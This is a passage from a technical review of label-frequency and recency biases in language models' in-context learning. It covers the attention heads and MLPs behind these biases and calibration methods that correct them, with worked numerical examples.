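| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 |

Both effects grow with model size, but the effect of the demonstrations grows faster. When the labels are exchanged, the two effects cancel almost exactly in the smallest model, while in the largest the effect of the demonstrations is stronger by about a nat.

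$P$ doesn't measure common token bias if the test inputs are balanced. A constant preference for "animal" raises the margin when "animal" is correct and lowers it by the same amount when "food" is correct, so the two effects cancel in the average. To detect the bias, we'd have to calculate $P$ separately for each class and compare the results.

The calculation also assumes that the effects of the demonstrations and of the words' meaning add, which may not be true. Demonstrations with ordinary labels can help the model recognise the task, which would make it rely more on meaning than it does with exchanged labels. Half of that difference would count towards $R$. In the 4B model, $R$ is 2.87 nats, while the whole margin with arbitrary labels is only about 1.6. Part of the gap comes from the additional heads that copy ordinary words, but some may come from the words' meaning.

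MLPs seem to supply much of the effect of meaning. When Gao and Gao removed all the MLPs except a few late ones, the margin fell by 3.8 nats with ordinary labels and by 1.1 with arbitrary ones. The difference of 2.7 nats is close to $P$, which was between 2.2 and 2.7 nats in the three models they studied most closely. It measures $P$ only roughly, because the model also uses MLPs to represent what the sentences are about.

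Some attention heads reduce the effect of meaning, $P$. Removing these heads one at a time raised $P$ by a total of 1.7 nats in the 0.6B model, 2.1 in the 1.7B, 3.6 in the 4B and 4.0 in the 8B. Gao and Gao think this helps explain why larger models follow exchanged labels better. It may, but $P$ still more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest, so the heads at most slowed its growth. The margin with exchanged labels rose because $R$ grew even more.

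Accuracy also shows a near tie between demonstrations and meaning. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight SST-2 demonstrations with ordinary or exchanged labels. Its accuracy against the true labels was 92.5% with ordinary labels and 47.4% with exchanged ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts can't override the meaning of label words in models of this size. I think that's too strong. One demonstration with an exchanged label lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on the sentiment tasks, and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the demonstrations had a large effect that grew with their number. The experiment stopped at eight, when they had roughly cancelled the meaning of the words.

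Demonstrations can also help in ways that don't depend on correct pairings. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the same model scored 40.6% without demonstrations and 71.6% with eight demonstrations whose labels were swapped. Copying the labels of matching demonstrations should have lowered its score. The demonstrations may have removed a bias towards one answer, but we can't check because Krishna Kumar doesn't report how often the model gave each answer.

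### Do the last MLPs favour the majority label?

MLPs could also contribute to majority label bias. Gao and Gao describe the last MLPs in Qwen3-4B as a prior towards the label seen most often. On prompts with twelve demonstrations, these MLPs lowered the average margin by 0.11 nats. When Gao and Gao changed the prompt so that the other label became correct, the margin fell by 1.33 nats, while the last MLPs' contribution to it rose by 0.25 nats.

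But these prompts had six demonstrations per label, so neither label was more frequent. The figures show that the last MLPs push against the answer that attention supports, but this could only be making the model less confident. To test whether the MLPs respond to label frequency, one would have to vary the number of demonstrations per label and measure the MLPs' contribution.

Even if the MLPs do respond to label frequency, attention must first bring information about the label counts to the answer position. The MLPs would then be a later step in how the prompt's labels affect the answer, unlike the model's preferences for certain words, which exist without demonstrations.

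### A judge that leans towards "yes"

A label prior could explain why opposite label imbalances sometimes have unequal effects, as they did for the Llama-3.1-8B judge in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*. When three of the four demonstrations were accepting, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA, but three rejecting demonstrations produced no comparable drop.

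The paper attributes the asymmetry to the judge's existing lean towards "Yes". Suppose that lean is 1 nat, and a three-to-one majority among the demonstrations shifts the judge by 1 nat towards the majority label. If an answer's content favours neither verdict, three "Yes" demonstrations and one "No" give a lean of 2 nats towards "Yes". Three "No" demonstrations and one "Yes" only cancel the existing lean, so the verdicts tie and the judge doesn't become too strict.

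The judge showed no such lean with balanced prompts, though, and little sign of a general one without demonstrations. With no demonstrations, it accepted 77.7% of answers on the full MSVD-QA test set, well above the 63.5% that people accepted in a sample of 200. On NExT-QA, it accepted 55.1%, slightly below the human rate of 56.5%. Yet the rise with three accepting demonstrations was larger on NExT-QA.

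A fixed lean also doesn't by itself give opposite pushes unequal effects. If the log-odds of "Yes" follow a bell curve across the answers, and a push toward "Yes" raises acceptance on NExT-QA from 55% to 86%, an equal push toward "No" would lower it from 55% to about 21%. The actual rate with three rejecting demonstrations was 58%. The lean could still explain the asymmetry if it left many answers just below the threshold for acceptance and few just above it. Alternatively, "No" labels may affect the model less than "Yes" labels do. The paper didn't record the logits of "Yes" and "No", which would help decide between these explanations.

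Three accepting demonstrations made the judge more likely to answer "Yes" to both good and bad answers, much as a lower threshold for acceptance would. On NExT-QA, it accepted 106 of the 113 answers that people accepted, up from 71 with one of the balanced sets, and 66 of the 87 that people rejected, up from 40.

Each imbalance had only one set of demonstrations, so the mix of question types could also have affected the results. The accepting set had one question about causes, two about timing and one asking for a description, while the others had two about causes, one about timing and one asking for a description. The paper argues that the mix can't matter much, because the judge's acceptance rate differed by only about 9 points between question types. But that comparison varies the type of the test question, not the types in the demonstrations.

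The content of a demonstration can matter a lot. On MSVD-QA, acceptance with a single "No" demonstration was 65.0% or 77.0%, depending on the example, compared with 78.1% or 78.7% with a single "Yes" demonstration. The asymmetry between "Yes" and "No" is also not universal. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with medical images, positive diagnoses rose almost linearly with the share of positive demonstrations.

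### What a fuller model of the margin needs

Label transfer is one term in a longer sum. For a test input $x$, we can write the log-odds of "Positive" over "Negative" roughly as

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{Positive})}{P(\text{Negative})} = g\,T(x) + M(x) + b + d + C$$

Here $T$ is the label information that the reader heads could bring from the demonstrations, and $g$ is how strongly they read it. $M$ is the effect of what the label words mean for this input, $b$ is the bias toward one of the label words, and $d$ is the bias caused by the dataset's vocabulary. $C$ is what later heads and MLPs add or subtract in response to the other terms.

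The factor $g$ is needed because the reader heads don't always read the labels. Gao and Gao found that a signal at the answer position indicates whether any label in the prompt is repeated. Without a repeated label, the reader heads put most of their attention on the first token, and little label information reaches the answer. The models retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Adding the signal artificially to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin by 1.75 nats in the 0.6B model and 1.11 in the 8B. Repetition can therefore strengthen the influence of all the labels, in addition to giving one label a larger share of the attention. When $g$ is small, the other terms largely determine the answer.

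Label frequency and order can change $g$, $T$ and $C$. The terms $b$ and $d$ stay the same when the demonstrations change, but they affect how many answers a given change reverses. If the model already leans 3 nats towards "hate", another nat in that direction changes few answers, while a nat towards "neutral" may change many or none, depending on the content of the tweets. Two models with the same attention bias can therefore differ greatly in how biased their answers are.

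## Do repairs to attention remove the biases?

If the reader heads favour frequent and late labels, correcting their output should make the model's answers less biased. Yu and Ananiadou designed one repair for each bias and applied both to the twelve heads they had found in each of Llama-7B and GPT-J. Both repairs reduced the bias, but most of it remained.

### Amplifying the rarer label

Suppose a prompt has three "bar" demonstrations and two "foo" ones. The repair for majority label bias has four steps:

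1. Divide the larger label count by the smaller, which gives 3/2 = 1.5.
2. Multiply this ratio by a constant of 0.03, which gives 0.045.
3. In each of the twelve heads, take the value-output vectors at the "foo" positions, weight them by attention as usual, and multiply them by 0.045.
4. Add the results to the final vector at the answer position, just before the model turns it into logits.

The vector added is therefore

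$$0.03 \times \frac{n_{\text{majority}}}{n_{\text{minority}}} \sum_{\text{heads}} \; \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{rarer label}} \alpha_p\, v_p W_O$$

The attention weights themselves don't change. The rarer label just gets some extra credit for the attention it already receives.

Yu and Ananiadou tested this on the prompts from which they had removed one random demonstration. The correct answer was always "foo", so removing a "foo" demonstration usually lowered accuracy and removing a "bar" demonstration usually raised it. A perfect repair would undo both changes, which means lowering accuracy in the second case. These are the two changes added together, in percentage points:

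| Dataset | Llama-7B before | Llama-7B after | GPT-J before | GPT-J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 10 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| News topics | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Amazon reviews | 23 | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| SST-2 | 19 | 15 | 8 | 6 |

The reported average reduction is 29.1% in Llama-7B and 14.9% in GPT-J. About 10 of the original 14 points remained in Llama-7B, and about 4 of 5 in GPT-J. (The GPT-J effects are so small that rounding matters. The rounded figures in the table imply a reduction of 24%.)

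The repair made GPT-J perform worse on financial news, the only case where removing a demonstration hadn't changed accuracy as expected. The repair corrects for a preference for the frequent label, so it can introduce an error when the model has no such preference.

With two to four demonstrations per label before the removal, the multiplier on the extra vector is between 0.04 and 0.06. If that vector is on the same scale as the heads' original output, adding it strengthens the rarer label's direct contribution by only 4% to 6%, which can reverse an answer only when the two labels are nearly tied. Yu and Ananiadou measured accuracy, so we don't know how much the margins between the labels changed.

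I also don't think the result is strong evidence that attention causes the bias. The repair counts the labels and shifts the prediction towards the rarer one. Adding a suitable amount directly to the rarer label's logit would also reduce majority label bias, whatever its source. The size of Yu and Ananiadou's shift depends on attention, but they didn't compare it with a shift that doesn't depend on attention.

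### Removing position from the reader heads

The repair for recency bias is a better test because it removes a suspected cause instead of compensating for the bias. Yu and Ananiadou recalculated the output of the twelve heads using the attention weights they had computed without the positional contribution, then measured accuracy across the same four demonstration orders as before.

The standard deviation of accuracy across these orders fell by an average of 23.4% in Llama-7B, from about 31 to 24 percentage points, and by 10.6% in GPT-J, from about 38 to 34. A standard deviation of 24 points is still very large, the same as if two orders gave 98% accuracy and two gave 50%.

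The results also varied between datasets. In Llama-7B, the standard deviation fell from 26 points to 15 on Amazon reviews but only from 42 to 39 on news topics. In GPT-J, it fell from 27 to 16 on news topics and only from 41 to 40 on hate speech.

The same change reduced the spread of the heads' attention weights by about 40% in both models, but it reduced the spread of accuracy much less. One likely reason is that it corrected only twelve heads, when dozens may carry labels. Another is that later components may not have received the corrected output. Yu and Ananiadou compare their method to a shortcut from each head to the final vector. Such a shortcut would not correct what reaches the logits through later heads and MLPs, which in Qwen3-4B is about two thirds of what the readers collect. The repair also does not change the early layers, where Yu and Ananiadou think some of the recency bias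 arises.

A smaller spread in accuracy across demonstration orders isn't always an improvement, because a repair could produce it by making the good orders worse. To rule this out, we'd need the accuracy for each order before and after the repair.

### Masking biased components

Yu and Ananiadou tried to correct heads that help the model answer. In *UniBias*, Zhou and colleagues instead remove components that do little except favour a label. They select heads and MLP vectors that add to the label logits, favour one label and contribute almost the same amount for every test input.

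To measure how much an MLP vector's contribution varies across inputs, they use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the vector's coefficients divided by their mean. Coefficients of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 give about 4%, so the vector contributes almost the same amount whatever the input. Coefficients of 0, 2 and 4 have the same mean but give 82%, so that vector's contribution depends on the input and the vector should stay.

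The method searches for the thresholds that make the average label logits most balanced, then sets the selected components to zero. On SST-2, 80 combinations of thresholds for the MLP vectors selected only four different sets of components.

The search uses 20 labelled examples per class in addition to the demonstrations. The labels are used only to ensure that every class is equally represented. If the classes are already balanced, about 40 unlabelled examples per class work as well. If they aren't, the search may remove a justified preference for the more common classes.

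Masking both kinds of component raised average accuracy over 12 datasets by about 3 points in both Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 13B. It also made accuracy depend less on the prompt. In the 7B model, the standard deviation of accuracy across five sets of demonstrations fell from 6.0 points to 0.6 on SST-2, and from 12.4 to 3.2 on TREC, a question-classification task. When Zhou and colleagues separately varied the choice of demonstrations, their order and the prompt format, accuracy varied by 8 to 26 points without masking and by less than 4 with it.

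They then masked the same eight attention heads for every task, chosen because the search had often selected them, instead of running a new search each time. This raised average accuracy on six datasets from 70.8% to 74.0%, compared with 74.8% for the full method. One of the eight is head 29 in layer 16, which attends mostly to the last demonstration. The result is consistent with such heads harming accuracy in general. But we can't isolate head 29's contribution because all eight were masked together, and average accuracy doesn't show whether the model stopped favouring the last label.

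Because the search selects for balanced labels, it might also succeed with components that play no special part in the bias. Zhou and colleagues don't report what happens when the same search chooses among random sets of heads. If random sets worked equally well, masking would be a complicated way of subtracting a constant.

### Correcting the output instead

A constant is easier to subtract at the output. Zhao and colleagues do this with contextual calibration. They keep the demonstrations, replace the test input with something that has no content, such as "N/A", and record the probability of each label. Since "N/A" is neither positive nor negative, they attribute any preference to bias. They then divide the probabilities for each real test input by these values:

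$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{P(y \mid \text{N/A}, C)}$$

Here $C$ is the prompt up to the test input $x$. With one negative and one positive demonstration, in that order, GPT-3 rated the input "N/A" 61.8% Positive and 38.2% Negative. Suppose it rates a real review 55% Positive and 45% Negative. The corrected scores are 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for Positive and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for Negative, so the prediction changes to Negative. With two labels, this is the same as subtracting ln(0.618/0.382), or 0.48 nats, from the log-odds of Positive, or predicting Positive only when its original probability is above 61.8% instead of 50%.

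Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities from three content-free inputs, one of which is an empty string. With four demonstrations, this calibration raised the average SST-2 accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 59.1% to 79.9%. The 175-billion-parameter model gained little on SST-2, where it was already at 93.6%, but rose from 61.0% to 85.9% on news topics. On DBPedia, adding a single demonstration had lowered the smaller model's accuracy, but with calibration it raised accuracy from 38.7% to 61.6%. The choice of prompt still mattered. On SST-2 with four demonstrations, the standard deviation of the smaller model's accuracy across prompts fell only from 10.2 points to 7.8.

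Contextual calibration never touches attention, but it can correct a bias that attention causes. Take the earlier toy head with one "foo" and three "bar" demonstrations, where a match adds 1 to the attention logit. Its contribution to "foo" over "bar" is proportional to the difference between the two labels' shares of attention. An empty input matches neither label, so "foo" gets a quarter of the attention and "bar" gets three quarters. Subtracting that difference from the others gives:

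| Test input | Difference before correction | Difference after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles the "foo" demonstration | −0.05 | +0.45 |
| Resembles the "bar" demonstrations | −0.78 | −0.28 |
| Empty | −0.50 | 0 |

Before the correction, the model favours "bar" for both kinds of input, and afterwards it favours the right label for each. The success of calibration is not evidence for or against the attention explanation, because calibration would work equally well whether the lean of 0.50 came from attention or from an MLP.

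Calibration can also remove a useful lean towards the more frequent label. If three of four representative demonstrations are positive, Bayes' rule justifies a lean of 0.69 nats towards Positive. An ideal model would show the same lean on the input "N/A", so contextual calibration would remove it.

### Inputs that are not really empty

Contextual calibration is weak because it assumes that "N/A" is neutral. Fei and colleagues found that using "N/A" to calibrate GPT-J on sentiment tasks biased the model towards the positive label. Contextual calibration also can't detect a bias caused by the dataset's vocabulary. Their alternative, domain-context calibration, draws random words from the unlabelled test texts to make an input of average length. This input keeps the dataset's vocabulary but has little overall meaning. The method averages the label probabilities over 20 such inputs, then divides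 the label probabilities for each real input by those averages.

On the three tweet datasets with a strong vocabulary effect, GPT-J scored 50.8 macro-F1 with eight demonstrations. Contextual calibration lowered this to 48.4, while domain-context calibration raised it to 64.2. GPT-3 scored 47.4 without calibration, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with domain-context calibration.

Both methods can fail on tasks that compare two texts, as Zhou, Wan and colleagues found with Google's PaLM 2 models in *Batch Calibration* (2024). One such task, QNLI, asks whether a sentence answers a question. When both texts are "N/A", they match, so the model leans towards saying that the sentence answers the question. On QNLI, contextual calibration reduced the smaller PaLM 2 model's accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%.

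Batch calibration averages each label's score over a batch of real test inputs, rather than artificial ones, and subtracts that average from the label's score for each input. Accuracy over 13 tasks rose from 66.2% to 74.4% in the smaller model and from 75.2% to 81.1% in the larger one. Contextual calibration gave 62.4% and 77.8%, respectively. About ten unlabelled test inputs were enough for good results. In a test on one dataset, demonstration order made little difference to accuracy after batch calibration.

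This method assumes that the batch has a reasonable mix of labels. Suppose an unbiased model gives a typical positive review log-odds of 2 nats and a typical negative one −2, and 90% of the batch is positive. The average is then 1.6 nats. Subtracting it leaves the typical positive review at 0.4, still correctly labelled, but moves a milder positive review from 1 nat to −0.6, so it is mislabelled Negative.

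Output corrections can do nearly as well as changes inside the model. In the *UniBias* experiments, average accuracy over the 12 datasets was:

| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Contextual calibration | 68.5% | 73.1% |
| Domain-context calibration | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Masking biased heads and MLP vectors | 70.5% | 75.5% |

Masking did best, but it also used extra labelled examples, which contextual and domain-context calibration don't need. The comparison also leaves out batch calibration.

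A constant correction such as contextual calibration can't always repair the bias. In Liu's experiment with only one label in the prompt, calibration left Pythia-1B's accuracy on the negation task at 0%. The 40-point gap that remained on the animal task is weaker evidence of this limit, because calibration had brought the model to about the accuracy it reached with balanced labels.

### A correction that follows the prompt

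Some systems choose new demonstrations for each test input, usually ones that resemble it. Each prompt then has its own label counts and order, so a single correction can't fit them all. Calibrating every prompt separately would work, but contextual calibration requires three extra model runs per test input.

Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, estimate the correction from the prompt itself. As a language model processes a prompt, it calculates a probability for each demonstration's label just before reaching it. The surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability:

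$$\text{surprise}_j = -\ln P(y_j \mid x_j, \text{demonstrations } 1 \text{ to } j-1)$$

Tan and colleagues added different demonstrations to a fixed prompt and found that a more surprising label shifted the model's label prior further towards that label. For example, the label "Negative" has a surprise of 0.11 nats if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 nats if the probability is 0.1.

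Their method makes a list of numbers for each demonstration, one for each label. The number is positive for the label that appears and negative for the others, and its size depends on the probability the model gave that label. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, takes these lists in order and outputs an adjustment $a_y$ for each label. The corrected score is

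$$\ln P_{\text{corrected}}(y) = \ln P(y) + a_y$$

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The network learns its adjustments from labelled examples.

With three demonstrations per prompt, average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 74.1% to 78.7% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 77.4% to 81.0% in the 7B model. Batch calibration reached 76.5% in the 3B model and 78.8% in the 7B model.

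Another experiment makes me doubt that surprise is the main reason for the improvement. Tan and colleagues kept the sign of each number but set its size to 1, so the network received only the sequence of labels. On SST-2, the entailment task MNLI, the paraphrase task MRPC and QNLI, this changed the 3B model's accuracy by less than a point, and accuracy on MNLI was slightly higher without the sizes. The network may mostly be learning how label counts and order bias the model, plus a constant correction. That would be useful in practice, but it wouldn't show which components produce the bias.

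Tan and colleagues also report an "anti-recency bias", a shift away from the most recent labels. This fits the suppressor heads that Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B, although Tan and colleagues didn't examine the model's internals. Because of this bias, a repair that always makes the last label less likely would make some models worse.

### Balancing the labels and averaging over orders

Another option is to use the same number of demonstrations for each label in the prompt. This removes the imbalance that causes majority label bias, but also any information the label counts carry. It doesn't remove recency bias, since GPT-3 is still biased toward Negative when two positive demonstrations are followed by two negative ones.

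Liu recommends ending the prompt with a correctly labelled demonstration whose label differs from the others. This corrected every answer in the experiment with "cat" labels, but all the test inputs described dogs. The extra demonstration may therefore have replaced one bias with another by making the model answer "dog" to any input.

Averaging over orders is safer. Suppose the test input supports Positive by 0.5 nats and the model has a recency bias of 1 nat. The order N N P P gives log-odds of 1.5 nats for Positive, and P P N N gives −0.5. Their average is 0.5, which matches the input's support. If the model is also biased toward the word "Positive" by 0.75 nats, the average is 1.25, because that bias is present in both orders. Averaging removes the effect of order but not a general label prior, so combining it with calibration can help.

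Averaging over orders takes one run of the model per order. If the errors from different random orders are independent, averaging four orders halves the typical error and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter. The benefit depends on how large the errors were. Chlon and colleagues gained almost nothing on MMLU by averaging sixteen orders. Averaging could help more on prompts like those of Gao and Gao, where shuffling often moved the margin by more than a nat.

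### From a repair to a cause

If changing a head's output reduces a bias, the head can influence that bias, but it needn't be the main cause. Suppose a model leans towards "bar" by 1 nat, of which the reader heads supply 0.2 nats and other components 0.8. Strengthening "foo" in the reader heads by 0.3 nats removes 30% of the lean, more than those heads caused. If attention instead supplies the whole nat through dozens of heads, perfectly correcting twelve that together supply 0.3 nats also removes 30%. Yu and Ananiadou's reduction of 29.1% is compatible with either case, so we can't read it as the share of majority label bias that attention causes.

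The recovery percentages in Liu's patching experiment can't be read as shares of the cause either. Patching a single head in Pythia-1B recovered 16.7% of the lost probability of "dog", but patching eight recovered 129.8%.

The most important missing control is to change random heads by the same amount. For Yu and Ananiadou's first repair, one could choose twelve random heads from the same layers and scale their output at the rarer label's positions until the added vector is as long as the one the repair adds. For the second, one could remove the positional contribution from twelve random heads. If these changes reduced the biases as much as the repairs did, the heads chosen for the repairs would have no special role.

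Such controls can overturn a plausible result. Gao and Gao identified heads that write the class of a sentence into its label position, but removing six of the best candidates had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers, because the function was spread over too many heads. But removing the suppressor heads had an effect several times larger than removing random ones.

The amplification repair should also be compared with adding an equally large amount directly to the rarer label's logit. If both worked equally well across prompts, we'd have no reason to prefer the attention repair. If the attention repair worked better on prompts where the heads had attended least to the rarer label, that would be evidence that it corrects the cause of the bias. A similar test would amplify the frequent label instead, which should increase the bias.

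## Can attention measurements predict which prompts will be biased?

If attention causes much of the two biases, measuring it should help us predict how untested prompts will behave. Most attention results so far don't attempt this. Yu and Ananiadou started from two biases that other researchers had already reported, and showed that attention in twelve heads changed in the direction their explanation requires. Gao and Gao's sum of contributions comes within 0.05 nats of the model's logit, but it uses outputs from the same run that produced the answer, so it too describes behaviour that has already been observed.

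Predicting attention on new prompts is harder, because a fitted formula has to give the right attention weights for label counts, lengths or orders outside the fitted range. Predicting the answers is harder still, because even a formula that gets every attention weight right could miss a label prior or a group of suppressor heads that reverses the answer.

### A formula for the readers' attention

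Gao and Gao tested whether one short formula could predict how much attention a head gives to the labels of matching demonstrations:

$$m = \frac{n_m e^{L}}{B + (N - n_m) + n_m e^{L}}, \qquad B = e^{L_{\text{sink}}} + n_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $m$ is the share of the head's attention at the answer position that goes to the labels of demonstrations in the test input's class. Of the $N$ demonstrations, $n_m$ match that class. $L$ is the attention logit of a matching label position, with the logit of a non-matching one set to zero. $B$ covers everything outside the label positions. In it, $L_{\text{sink}}$ is the logit of the first token, and $n_{\text{rest}}$ is what all the other words in the prompt add to the softmax total.

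This is the ordinary softmax with the positions sorted into groups, so it holds by definition. The empirical claim is that $L$, $L_{\text{sink}}$ and $n_{\text{rest}}$ stay the same for a given head when the prompt changes. (The last two appear only in the sum $B$, so the data determine only two numbers per head.) Take a hypothetical head with $L = 2$ and $B = 20$. If twelve demonstrations are split evenly between two classes, six match and together get 63% of the attention. If they are split among six classes, two match and together get 33%.

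Gao and Gao fitted the constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations and two, three, four or six classes. They included every head that gave at least 3% of its attention to label positions. The formula matched the measured attention to within 0.1 for 127 of the 140 included heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of the 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. This tolerance is lenient for many of the heads. The least selective ones gave matching labels only a few hundredths of their attention, so a prediction of zero would also have been within 0.1.

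Gao and Gao then predicted attention on prompts with one demonstration per class, without refitting anything. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama, although about three in ten Qwen heads were off by more than 0.1. The formula failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. They had decided beforehand that a median error below 0.07 would count as a success, but the median errors were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. For more than nine in ten heads, the formula predicted too much attention to the matching labels.

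### A nearly fixed amount for matching labels

The longer prompts showed why the formula failed. Qwen's most selective heads put 34% to 36% of their attention on the first token, however many labels matched and whether the prompt had twelve demonstrations or eighteen. In Llama, the figure was 42% to 45%. The total attention on matching labels also hardly grew as their number increased. In one Qwen head, it was 18% with six matching labels and 19% with nine. Adding three labels with the same attention logit to the softmax, with the other logits unchanged, would have raised the total to about 25%.

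For the total attention on matching labels to stay constant under a softmax when their number grows from six to nine, each one's logit has to fall by ln(9/6), or about 0.41 nats, relative to the other positions. Gao and Gao can't yet explain what lowers it. The total isn't completely fixed. Within the twelve-demonstration prompts, it rose for the most selective readers from about 45% with two matching labels to between 60% and 80% with six, and it seems to level off as labels are added.

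If this also happened in unbalanced prompts, majority label bias would look very different. Suppose a head has an $L$ of 1 and a $B$ of 12. The table compares the ordinary softmax with a head that always divides its attention as it does in the balanced prompt. Each entry is the attention to the correct label minus the attention to the other one:

| Demonstrations with the correct label, out of twelve | Ordinary softmax | Fixed totals |
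|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.03 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

If the attention totals are fixed, the tipping condition no longer applies, and label frequency has no effect on this head until one label disappears from the prompt. But Gao and Gao report fixed totals only for the first token and the matching labels. If attention to non-matching labels kept growing with their number, a frequent wrong label could still overtake a rare correct one. Frequency mattered in Llama-7B, where removing one random demonstration changed accuracy. In that model, either the totals aren't fixed or something else produces the effect.

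A good fit to the prompts in Gao and Gao's experiments is no evidence that the formula works when one label is more frequent than another, because every class in a prompt had the same number of demonstrations. The correct label had fewer demonstrations only when the prompt had more classes. With six classes, two labels match and ten don't, but those ten are five different labels that appear twice each, so none is more frequent than the correct one. In an unbalanced prompt with two classes, all ten could be "bar", which would then be five times as frequent as the correct label. The formula gives the same value of $m$ in both cases.

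### A signal that depends on repeated labels

The formula also treats the sink's logit as a constant, but in Qwen it depends on whether any label in the prompt appears twice. Gao and Gao found that sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 mark repeated labels by attending from each label to earlier copies of it. Heads in layers 20 to 23 then average these marks over the label positions and write the result along one direction of the residual stream at the answer position. The position along that direction was about +18 in prompts with repeated labels and −21 in matched prompts without them. Removing the sixteen heads lowered the +18 to about zero, so they supply roughly half of the difference. Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from.

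This signal changes the reader heads' query vectors so that they match the first token less well. When Gao and Gao added it to prompts without repeated labels, the sink's logit fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels in three strong readers. The logit difference between matching and non-matching labels grew by less than half a nat. The signal therefore mainly affects how much the heads read from the labels, and much less which label they attend to most.

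It applies to the whole prompt. A label that appears only once can still be retrieved correctly if other labels repeat, so adding a second "bar" can make the model start reading the only "foo". Take a head with an $L$ of 1 for the "foo" demonstration, which matches the test input, and suppose that the first repeated label lowers the sink's logit from 4.1 to 0.85:

| Demonstrations | Attention to "foo" | Attention to "bar" | Difference |
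|---|---|---|---|
| One "foo", one "bar" | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| One "foo", two "bar" | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| One "foo", three "bar" | 0.34 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

The second "bar" strengthens the head's support for "foo", and the third reverses it. A predictor based on the assumption that every extra "bar" makes "bar" more likely would be wrong about the effect of the second.

In a task with only two labels, any prompt with three or more demonstrations must repeat a label, so this abrupt change can happen only in very short prompts. It matters more in tasks with many classes, where a developer may include one demonstration of each. The size of the change also varies between models. When no label was repeated, Qwen still answered with one of the labels on 10% of prompts, and Llama did so on 67%.

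Training data may explain why models learn such a signal. Gao and Gao trained small transformers on similar tasks, and the signal appeared only when prompts without repeated labels had unpredictable answers, so copying a label from those prompts never helped predict the answer.

The repeat signal also complicates the formula's success on prompts with one demonstration per class. No label repeats in those prompts, so the sink's logit should be higher than in the prompts used for fitting. The median error of 0.07 is compatible with a higher logit, since many of the heads had little attention on the labels.

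### From attention to answers

Even a perfect prediction of $m$ wouldn't be enough to predict the model's answer. On Gao and Gao's prompts with twelve demonstrations, Qwen's average margin was 0.68 nats. The attention heads in layers 21 to 29, which include the main readers, directly contributed only 0.14 nats. Heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66, largely by passing on what the readers had collected, and the last MLPs subtracted 0.11. To predict the margin, we'd also have to know how these later components respond to an unbalanced prompt.

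Gao and Gao made one prediction about the margin from measurements of individual heads. They calculated that removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last layers would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The margin fell by 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. The margin moved in the predicted direction, but the result is too uncertain to show that the method works.

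*Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) came closer to predicting answers directly from attention. Kernel regression predicts a label by a weighted vote of known examples, giving more weight to those that are more similar to the new one. The paper treated each of GPT-J's 448 attention heads as such a vote. For each head, it took the largest attention weight within each demonstration, added up these weights by label, and checked whether the label with the larger total matched GPT-J's answer.

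The best head for each task agreed with GPT-J on 63% to 86% of test inputs across six datasets. A single head used for all six agreed on 62% to 82%. This is decent evidence that some heads' attention correlates with the answer, and it is consistent with the AUC of nearly 0.8 in Wang and colleagues' study of label words. But Han and colleagues chose the best heads by their agreement on the same tasks, and with 448 candidates some of that agreement is luck. They also needed the attention weights from the run that produced the answer, so the answer was already available by the time they could predict it.

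The most important missing comparison for our question is with always guessing the same label. On a hate speech dataset of tweets, GPT-J was right only 54% of the time, while the best head matched GPT-J's predictions 77% of the time. If GPT-J gave the same label to 77% of the tweets, always guessing that label would match its predictions just as often. Han and colleagues don't report how often the model gave each label. They also say their theory can't explain order sensitivity, since a vote based only on similarity ignores order. The measured attention weights could still reflect order sensitivity, but the study didn't compare different orders.

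Internal measurements can also indicate which classes a model will confuse. Wang and colleagues found that the classes GPT2-XL confused tended to have similar key vectors at their label positions. This is useful for finding errors, but predicting a bias requires knowing whether the model will call too many numbers "location" or too many locations "number". The distance between two vectors can't show this because it is the same in both directions.

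### What simpler predictors achieve

Attention measurements are worth the trouble only if they predict bias better than something simpler. The label counts and the last label cost nothing to obtain. Suppose a task has the labels Positive and Negative, and define the lean of a prompt as the average log-odds of Positive over a balanced set of test inputs. A basic predictor is then

$$\text{lean} = b + \beta \ln\frac{n_P + 1}{n_N + 1} + r\,s$$

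Here $n_P$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of Positive and Negative demonstrations, and $s$ is +1 if the last label is Positive and −1 if it is Negative. The label prior is $b$, while $\beta$ and $r$ measure the effects of frequency and recency. With $\beta = 1$ and $b = r = 0$, this is the Bayesian shift from the label counts. For P P P N, a model with no label prior has a lean of $0.69\beta - r$, so it favours Negative if $r > 0.69\beta$.

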